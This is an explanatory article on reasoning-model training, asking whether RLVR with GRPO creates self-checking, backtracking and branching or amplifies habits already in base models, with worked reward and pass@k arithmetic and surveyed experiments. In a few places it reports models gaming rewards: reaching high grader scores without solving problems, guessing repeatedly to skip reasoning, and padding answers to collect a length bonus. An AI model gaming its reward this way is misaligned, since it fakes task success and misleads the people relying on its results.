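# Self-checking, backtracking and branching in reasoning models: new abilities or names for ordinary patterns?

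## Reasoning training and the behaviours in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by trial and error on problems with known answers. In the working, the model often seems to recheck a result, drop a failed approach, try another or split the task into parts, much as a careful person would with a hard problem. Developers did not reward these behaviours directly, and researchers disagree about what they are. The disagreement took its present form in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that came to write such passages even though its developers had given it no worked solutions to copy.

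### Tokens, base models and traces

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Anything the model has already written, including a word like "wait", is therefore part of the input it uses to compute the next token.

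A base model is the product of pretraining, in which developers adjust a model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge in the supplement that the base model had therefore seen a significant amount of written-out reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. The reasoning training therefore did not start from scratch, since a base model learns to continue text such as a forum post in which somebody catches their own arithmetic mistake.

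The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. One way to improve traces is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model imitates example texts. Human solutions have a drawback as examples, according to the *Nature* supplement, because people tend to leave out reflection and checking and write down only what worked. The other way to improve traces doesn't require example solutions.

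### One round of RLVR

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In RLVR, the model samples answers and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong. A right answer gets a fixed reward (10 in *Tulu 3*), and any other answer gets 0. The check compares the final answer with a reference answer for a mathematics problem, and can run the code on test cases for a programming problem.

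The Tülu team made its updates with PPO, an older algorithm that usually needs a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. DeepSeek had by then introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO needs fewer computing resources because it drops the second network and instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. Gong, Ye and colleagues note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) that researchers and developers still use GRPO widely.

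A round of GRPO begins with a batch of questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to take the figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the batch held 32 questions and the model wrote 16 complete answers to each, traces included, which makes 512 answers. The automatic check then assigns every answer its reward r. Next, the algorithm converts the rewards into what reinforcement learning calls advantages, group by group:

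A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a smaller group of eight answers to one question, two might be right. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If six of the eight were right, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer outcome counts for more, whether it is a success or a failure.

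In the last step, the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable in their contexts, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the change small, the method limits (clips) how much weight a single update can give to any change in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The next round samples from the updated model. No one supplies worked solutions, and the model trains only on text it has generated.

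If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one question scales exactly with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when the answers split evenly. If the model solves a question 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight will be all wrong (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A question that the model never solves contributes nothing unless training on other questions first enables the model to solve it sometimes.

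The most important detail for the dispute is that GRPO in its usual form, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, gives every token of an answer the same advantage, that of the answer as a whole. *BRIAR* (2026) notes that two popular variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, also spread one final score over all tokens. In the group above, then, a right answer may contain a sound step, a mistake, the word "wait", a correction and some padding, and every token gets +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also includes a version that assigns credit more finely, using a separate model to grade each step of the working. DeepSeek decided against such graders for R1-Zero, reasoning that models in large training runs tend to find ways to get high grades without solving the problem.

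R1-Zero was rewarded equally for a correct answer and for placing its working and answer between the right tags. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Neither the reward nor the prompt included anything about checking, doubting or starting again. The check for a correct answer usually doesn't cover the working either. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, point out that it often evaluates only the last few tokens, so a specious argument that happens to end on the correct number gets the same reward as a sound one.

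How can a habit of checking spread under such a reward? Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the answer in an appendix. Pick any feature that an answer either has or lacks, for instance that it contains "wait". In a group of G answers let n be right, and let the feature occur in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that have the feature gives

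√(n(G − n)) × ( k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) )

The square root is positive whenever the group is mixed, so the sign depends on the bracket. Training makes the feature more frequent if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose "wait" occurs in both right answers and in three of the six wrong ones. The bracket is 1 − 0.5 and the total is +1.73, so the word becomes more frequent. If it occurs in one right answer and four wrong ones, the total is −0.58 and the word becomes rarer. The derivation leaves out the two brakes and some constants, and it gives the direction of the pressure but not its exact size.

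Two consequences of this formula matter throughout the dispute. First, the push on a feature does not depend on why it is more common in right answers. "Wait" gets the same push whether it leads to corrections or just tends to accompany another habit that does lead to right answers. Second, a feature that occurs in none of the sampled answers has k⁺ = k⁻ = 0 and gets no direct push. A feature must appear in the samples before the reward can favour it, though it may appear very rarely and may combine pieces that were each quite common.

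### Pass@1 and pass@k

To tell whether training has given a model a new ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before, and a single attempt per problem is a poor guide to that. They therefore report two figures. Pass@1 is the share of sampled answers that are right, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

The usual way of estimating pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. For each problem one samples n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c right ones, and computes

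pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 4 there are 1,820 ways to pick four answers, and 1,001 of them use only the 14 wrong ones. The fraction is 0.55, so pass@4 is 0.45, while pass@1 for the same problem is 2/16 or 0.125. The reported figure is the average over all problems. It is tempting to skip the combinatorics and write 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴, which gives 0.41, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

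Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Codex solved 28.8 percent of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score one would get if an oracle picked the best of the k answers, so it measures whether the model can solve a problem within k attempts, while pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Training that only makes already reachable answers more frequent should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k at large k roughly unchanged, whereas training that adds new abilities should raise both. The comparison also depends on temperature. For one Codex model the best setting was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps when many samples are drawn. A model that looks weak at large k may only have been sampled at too low a temperature.

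### Four behaviours on one trace

The names of the behaviours are easiest to explain with an example, an invented reasoning trace that is shorter and tidier than real ones. In it, a model works out how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.

| Line | Trace | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll count the multiples of 3, then the multiples of 5, and add. | Decomposition |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53. | (ordinary step) |
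| 3 | Wait, let me test this on 1 to 15. The same method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 has only 7 numbers. | Self-verification |
| 4 | I counted 15 twice, so 53 can't be right. Back to the sum: there are 6 multiples of 15, and 53 − 6 = 47. | Backtracking |
| 5 | Alternatively, go by blocks of 15. Each block has 7 such numbers, six blocks make 42, and 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 bring it to 47. | Branching |

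Decomposition is splitting a problem into smaller goals. Some papers call it subgoal setting, including *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example "To solve this, we first need to...".

Self-verification is a passage that tests an earlier step or result, and backtracking is giving up a step or approach and resuming from an earlier point. The two often occur together, so counting them requires a rule for telling them apart. In the instructions for labelling traces in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the check alone is verification, and the turn to something else after a failed check is backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) has much the same rule. Under that rule, line 3 would still be self-verification if the small case had come out right and the trace had continued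 on the same course.

Branching is taking up two or more alternative approaches within one trace. It overlaps with backtracking, since a new approach often begins where an old one has failed, and the category "branch changing" in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) typically covers that situation. The count by blocks in line 5 is a branch even though nothing had failed. A labeller could reasonably call it self-verification as well, because it confirms the 47 already found. In this literature, "branch" can also mean one of the different ways in which separately sampled answers to the same problem continue. Saha and colleagues, for example, merge about 90 answers per question into a tree, which can have many branches even if no single answer tries more than one approach.

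Researchers often count reflective words, such as "check" or the "wait" in line 3, as signs of self-verification or backtracking, but a model can write these words without doing either. The scheme in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) has separate categories for voicing doubt (such as "Wait, let me check..."), checking a result, and correcting a specific error. A trace can contain any of these without the others. For example, it may express doubt and then repeat the same sum, or it may test a result by substitution with no sign of hesitation.

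Even where the doubt, the check and the correction come in a row, as they do here, "wait" could have at least three explanations. The model could have already detected the error and produced the word as a result, with something in its internal state marking 53 as suspect by the end of line 2. Or the word could have triggered the check. In human writing an objection tends to follow "wait", so the word could have made a test the likely continuation before anything had registered 53 as wrong, and the test then exposed the mistake. The word should then trigger checks after correct results too. Or "wait" could merely accompany the check, as a phrase that training has made common at such points, in which case the small case and the correction would still follow if the word were deleted.

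The trace is the same in all three cases. The reward does not distinguish them either, because the "wait" in an answer that ends on 47 gets the same credit whatever the word did. One account need not hold for every occurrence, and a model could well use the word differently on easy and hard problems.

Researchers disagree about all four behaviours, not only about this one word. On the new-ability view, RLVR gives the model reasoning procedures that the base model lacked. DeepSeek's researchers described their result this way, as "the emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns". On the amplification view, the behaviours are real but were already in the base model, and RLVR makes them more frequent or better timed, because, as Gandhi and colleagues put it, reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". On the surface-text view, names such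 as "self-verification" and "backtracking" describe how the trace reads, not what produces the answer.

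## The case for new abilities

The case that RLVR gives a model new abilities starts from what DeepSeek left out of R1-Zero's training. As an argument it goes roughly like this:

1. Neither the reward nor the prompt asked for self-verification or backtracking.
2. Both were rare when training began.
3. They became common as accuracy rose.
4. Therefore training created them, and they are part of why the model improved.

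Each of these steps appears in *DeepSeek-R1* or in the supplement to the *Nature* version, though DeepSeek's researchers don't number them like this. They deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could explore. They write that "we simply provide it with the right incentives" and that the model develops its problem-solving strategies by itself.

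GRPO can reward only what turns up in the samples, so the model must have produced its first checks before it was rewarded for checking. Someone who believes that training created a new ability can accept this. A base model that writes "let me check" in one answer out of a thousand, at no particular point, hardly has a procedure for finding its own mistakes. If the trained model regularly tests doubtful results and acts on what it finds, training has assembled something that the base model lacked, even if every piece was already there. Researchers can test this most directly in small models whose whole training they control. For R1-Zero, the evidence is indirect.

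### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Average pass@1 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers raised the score to 86.7 percent. Human entrants average about 38 percent. DeepSeek also used MATH, a standard set of problems in five levels of difficulty. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the model soon reached 90 to 95 percent on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55 to 90 percent.

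The most quoted evidence is a passage that DeepSeek's researchers call an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation in x and, some lines later, wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began squaring again.

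This certainly reads as backtracking, but it is weaker evidence that the model had caught a mistake. The algebra DeepSeek printed before the interruption is correct, the first steps after the interruption repeat it, and the printed passage stops before the answer. The lines DeepSeek left out may have contained an error.

Word counts are better evidence than a striking passage, which anyone can pick. Three experts each proposed reflective words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers infer that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

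These are raw counts, though, and DeepSeek's researchers describe answers as growing steadily longer throughout training, with traces of "hundreds to thousands of tokens". If the average trace grew from 600 tokens to 6,000, for example, a five- to sevenfold rise in the count would mean that the words had become 30 to 50 percent rarer per token. The ten-word total is therefore no evidence that the model reflected at a higher rate. It also includes "but" and "however", which any long argument contains.

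Longer answers alone do not explain the increase in "wait". If the model had used the word at a constant rate per token, its count would have grown with answer length from the start, but it hardly appeared for the first 4,000 steps or so. The model's way of writing therefore did change. The timing of the sharpest change is harder to interpret, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Its researchers attribute a jump in both accuracy and length at that step to the new limit, which fits poorly with their statement that the increase in thinking time came "solely" from the model's own adaptation. The new limit may also have caused some of the late spikes in "wait", but it can't explain the occasional uses before step 7,000.

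DeepSeek's team reduced its anthropomorphic wording in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The researchers kept the phrase "aha moment", but in the conclusion of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* they write only that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically", and they credit pretrained models with "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. In the supplement they come close to the amplification view, adding that pretraining enables the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out and improve the good ones.

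### Replications on other models

Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. That does not establish that the behaviours appear as reliably as the performance.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise and, unlike DeepSeek, did not reward format. Because they considered keywords a weak sign of reflection, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the behaviours in the models' answers to olympiad problems, and they reported the share of answers that contained each one.

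| Base model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, before and after (%) | Behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rise from near 0 to about 50% of answers |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Verification and listing of cases rise three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Verification and listing of cases rise three- to fourfold |
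| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the outset, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Common from the outset, little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare throughout |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best case for the new-ability view. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. Zeng and colleagues describe this reflection as emerging "from scratch". They also found that the trained model's pass@1 overtook the base model's pass@8, and that it stayed 13 to 30 points ahead in pass@k for k up to 128. They conclude that training does more than reorder answers the base model would have given anyway. Some of the lead may come from following instructions better and stopping properly, since they also note that base models often fail at both.

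The rest of the table makes the argument harder to defend, because accuracy can evidently rise without these behaviours. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 15 points while the behaviours appeared about as often as before, and Mistral-7B more than tripled its low score while showing almost none of them. A milder form of the length problem also remains, because a longer answer has more room for at least one check.

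*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. Average accuracy rose from 19 to 89 percent, and accuracy on puzzles with eight characters, which were not in the training data, rose from 1 to 67 percent. The model also improved on problems from two mathematics competitions, by 125 percent on the AIME and 38 percent on the AMC, relative to its earlier scores. This transfer from puzzles to mathematics gives some support to the new-ability view, though a strengthened old habit could transfer too.

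The way the behaviours appeared fits less well with the view that they are new abilities. Words such as "check" and "verify" became more frequent gradually, and Xie and colleagues already saw reflection and verification at step 10. They conclude that training probably has no sudden "aha moment". Ten updates is very little time to build a procedure, and the starting model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward also depended on format as well as the answer. They penalised answers that skipped the thinking section, and they tightened their format rules after the model tried shortcuts such as guessing repeatedly without reasoning. Answers containing "verify" earned more reward than answers without it, but answers containing "recheck" earned less, so reflective words did not always go with success.

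The premise that nobody asked for these behaviours fares worst in Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*. They call their method RLSP, and its reward is

R = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × exploration reward

The exploration reward ignores correctness. In one version it rises with the length of the answer, and in another GPT-4o scores the answer for effort and creativity. Even with the simple length bonus, every model tested came to backtrack, verify and explore alternatives in both mathematics and programming. With a reward for correctness alone, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so, and only in mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

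A model can earn a bonus for length by repeating itself, and some of the models did. The bonus doesn't require checking, so what the models wrote in the extra space is informative. In one geometry problem, Llama derived that a side of a rectangle had length zero, noted that a rectangle has an area, went back to an earlier step, found two incompatible expressions there and ended on the right answer. In another problem, it had the right answer by step 7 and spent 16 more steps confirming it. But the behaviours in most of these runs depended on a reward that favoured longer or more effortful answers, so those runs can't show what a reward for correctness does by itself.

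Zeng and colleagues saw verification increase in a Llama model rewarded only for correctness. The difference from Ye and colleagues' result may lie in the algorithm. They used PPO with a penalty for drift at every token, which adds up over a long answer, and both they and DeepSeek's researchers note that such a penalty can limit length. Ye and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models and used length as their main measure of search. They use "emergent" in a modest sense, for behaviour that a model does not show in ordinary step-by-step answers without special prompting, and they accept that backtracking and self-correction are implicitly present in pretraining data.

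### Two phases of training

If training does build procedures, it may do so in a particular order. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose two overlapping phases, based on eight text and vision models. First the model becomes reliable at low-level steps such as arithmetic and substitution. Later gains come mainly from strategy, including when to switch approach and when to go back. This order makes sense when training rewards the final answer, because one arithmetic slip can leave a good plan unrewarded.

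To separate planning from execution, Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They were looking for phrases like "Let's try a different approach." They counted tokens inside these phrases as planning tokens and all others as execution tokens. Early in training, the models' uncertainty about execution tokens fell sharply. Then the variety of planning phrases rose along with the length and accuracy of the models' answers. They measured variety as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each phrase's share of all planning phrases. They also had GPT-4o sort failed answers by cause, and planning errors declined more than other errors.

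They then built a training method on this, HICRA, which replaces the advantage A of each planning token with A + 0.2|A|. In a group with two right answers out of eight, a planning token's advantage would rise from 1.73 to 2.08 in a right answer and from −0.58 to −0.46 in a wrong one. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0 percent on AIME 2024 after HICRA and 24.9 percent after GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 8.3 percent after HICRA and 8.9 percent after GRPO, so the method does not help every model. The gains suggest that the planning phrases matter, although a stricter test would compare HICRA with giving the same boost to randomly chosen tokens.

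The two-phase account would explain why "wait" appeared so late in R1-Zero. But Wang and colleagues found that the first phase was short or missing in stronger models. They also identify planning by recurrent wording, so a wider range of phrases need not mean a wider range of plans. Despite the word "emergent" in their title, they trace the strategic layer to pretraining on human solutions. They describe reinforcement learning as "rediscovering" this layer, which means that the model masters strategies it had already seen in pretraining.

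### The argument from achievement

A different argument for new abilities is that by 2026 reasoning models were solving open research problems in mathematics. In May of that year, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed this growth by a fixed power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI says the model is a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous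 math problem* (2026).

The model cannot have copied this proof from its training data, since mathematicians had looked for a solution for 80 years without finding one. It also probably could not have completed a long and original argument without some way to notice bad ideas and drop them. This makes the view that reasoning models only imitate reasoning hard to defend.

The achievement is weaker evidence about where the ability came from. A model can prove a new theorem by applying familiar procedures with more knowledge or at greater length, and a single proof provides no comparison between the reasoning model and its base model. Success also does not show which part of a trace produced it. The decisive idea may have followed a check that exposed a false start, or it may equally have been a construction that the model recalled from another field, while the checks around it changed nothing.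 To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to intervene, for example by removing the checks from the trace and letting the model continue.

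## The case for amplified habits

According to the amplification view, a reasoning model's checking and backtracking come from habits that the base model picked up in pretraining. Part of this view is easy to test, because researchers can sample answers from a base model before any reasoning training and look for these behaviours.

### Reflection before training

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to base models from several families. They sampled 40,000 answers per model, eight per problem at each of ten temperatures, and searched them for phrases that suggest reflection. They excluded "wait" because base models may also write it in incoherent text. The Qwen2.5 models used reflective phrases most often, including "recheck" and "let's correct it". DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's think again", and Llama-3.1-8B used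 no reflective phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the "aha moment" appears at epoch 0, before the first update. Most open replications of R1-Zero build on Qwen2.5, so they started with the models in which reflective phrases were already most common.

R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model. A month later, the same team ran V3-Base on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt and found "a decent amount" of self-reflection (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). One answer about Pascal's triangle includes the words "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This time the team identified self-reflection by combining a list of 15 phrases with a check by GPT-4o-mini, because phrases alone can mislead. For example, a model that tries one value of k after another may write "check again" without reconsidering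 any earlier step.

Their count is generous because it includes any problem where at least one of the eight answers reflects. A habit found in 1 percent of answers would therefore show up on about 8 percent of problems. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reflected in about 0.6 percent of cases on MATH problems. A version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers reflected in almost all cases. Such figures also depend on the search terms. Searches using the February list found nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, but those using the March list often found "think again" in Llama models' answers.

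A base model's checks may also be useless. Liu and colleagues found four patterns in the reflections of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the model confirms a right answer, corrects a wrong one, introduces an error into a right one (in one case replacing x = 12 with x = 4), or keeps rechecking without reaching a valid answer. They call reflection that does not improve the solution "superficial self-reflection". In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in wrong answers. That comparison is rough, since hard problems probably lead to both more rechecking and more wrong answers.

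If base models reflect but do it badly, training can improve their reflection. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and an unreadable answer 0. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to finish in time and format its answer, and its responses became shorter. Then it began to earn the larger reward by retrying more, and response length surged. Liu and colleagues see the surge as the point where retrying, which the base model already did, starts to increase the reward, and they describe the whole process as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. Other researchers had taken this kind of surge for the aha moment.

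The conversion seems incomplete even in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 of its answers per problem and compared those with and without reflection. The reflective answers were no more accurate in nearly half of the comparisons.

Some of the growth in length may have nothing to do with reflection. GRPO in its original form averages each answer's update over the answer's tokens. In a group of eight with two right answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.00058 per token if the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may have contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's traces. The bias can't explain all of the growth, because it also favours short right answers over long ones, yet R1-Zero's right answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared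 with 621 for the base model's.

Accuracy can also rise while the habits stay the same. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent. The base model already wrote "recheck", and training did not make the word more frequent. Training also did little to increase the use of "retry" or "alternatively".

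This result counts against the idea that the model improved by learning to reflect. It also shows that training does not always amplify a habit. Perhaps "recheck" was no more common in right answers than in wrong ones, so the reward did not favour it. Yeo and colleagues offer other explanations: the model may have been too small, or its pretraining may have included too many short solutions. They also trained with a context of 4,096 tokens, which left little room for second attempts.

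### Qwen and Llama on the same game

If training amplifies habits a model already has, two models with different habits should improve by different amounts after the same training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Countdown with Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are about the same size. A typical puzzle gives the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, and (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 solves it. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

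GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the answers: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working from the target back to the given numbers. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size, which rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose together with its verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another, a kind of checking that counts of explicit checks would miss.

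Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of the resulting traces, a step they call priming.

| Priming for Llama-3.2-3B | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
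| Traces with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains; with all four behaviours, as good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with right solutions |
| Empty working | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the traces with all four behaviours | About 30–35% |

The placeholder result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to get used to longer answers. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, but a trace that tries a combination, rejects it and tries another demonstrates how to search even if it never reaches the answer. Reinforcement learning can then select the searches that succeed.

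Reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent in the Llama model primed with all four habits, while backward chaining and subgoal setting became less frequent. But each of those two persisted when a model was primed with only that habit and backtracking. So which habits training amplifies depends partly on what else the model can do.

Priming is supervised fine-tuning, so in these experiments Llama's new habits came from Claude, not from Llama's pretraining. The experiments show that starting habits matter on a game that rewards trial and error. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* that the useful amount of backtracking varies by task. They used programs to construct traces with a set number of wrong turns, fine-tuned three small models on them and then applied reinforcement learning. On Countdown, one wrong turn per trace worked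 best. Qwen2.5-3B reached 69.7 percent with one, 38.9 percent with none and 32.4 percent with three. On Arc-1D, an easier pattern puzzle, all three models did best with none, while on Sudoku they needed five or ten.

Without priming, reinforcement learning on Sudoku failed, and the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone. The amplification view predicts this failure, because the untrained Qwen2.5-3B solved none of the test puzzles, so there was no successful search for the reward to reinforce.

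### Errors planted on purpose

Counting phrases does not show whether a model without reasoning training can notice a mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had another model plant an error in them, for example by changing 1.5 to 15. The first model then continued from the altered text, which was presented as its own.

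| Model | Grade-school problems: no planted error → planted error (%) | MATH-500: no planted error → planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 → 10.8 | 59.0 → 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 → 9.3 | 45.4 → 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 → 12.1 | 57.8 → 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 → 43.1 | 75.0 → 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 → 41.8 | 85.1 → 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 → 66.4 | 85.5 → 61.6 |
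| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 → 89.3 | 91.9 → 90.0 |

The two large models without reasoning training recovered from the error in a good share of cases. In one, Llama 3.3 computed a wage from the wrong overtime rate in its working, then wrote that the problem gives a rate of 1.2, not 1.5. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies traits that are already present. The table also shows how much room there is for amplification, since the planted errors hardly affect R1, while the three smallest models usually fail.

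But these are chat models, which developers have already fine-tuned. The best evidence for base models comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by researchers at Essential AI. They gave 40 saved versions of the open model OLMo-2, from different points in pretraining, problems from six datasets along with faulty working that ended in "Wait,". An early version of the 7-billion-parameter model continued, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and dataset, the model recovered from the faulty working at least once. A single recovery is weak evidence, but accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

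The researchers also tested what the word "Wait," contributed. On one dataset they compared it with no trigger and with the words "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy followed a weighted average:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × M + (1 − e) × N

Here e is the share of answers in which the model goes on to acknowledge an error, M is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and N is the accuracy without a trigger, counting only recoveries in which the model does not mention the error. "Wait," therefore helped to the extent that it led the model to acknowledge an error. The word can trigger a check, at least in these base models.

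An ability that a model has but seldom uses is just what the amplification view needs, and Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to measure the gap. The same error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

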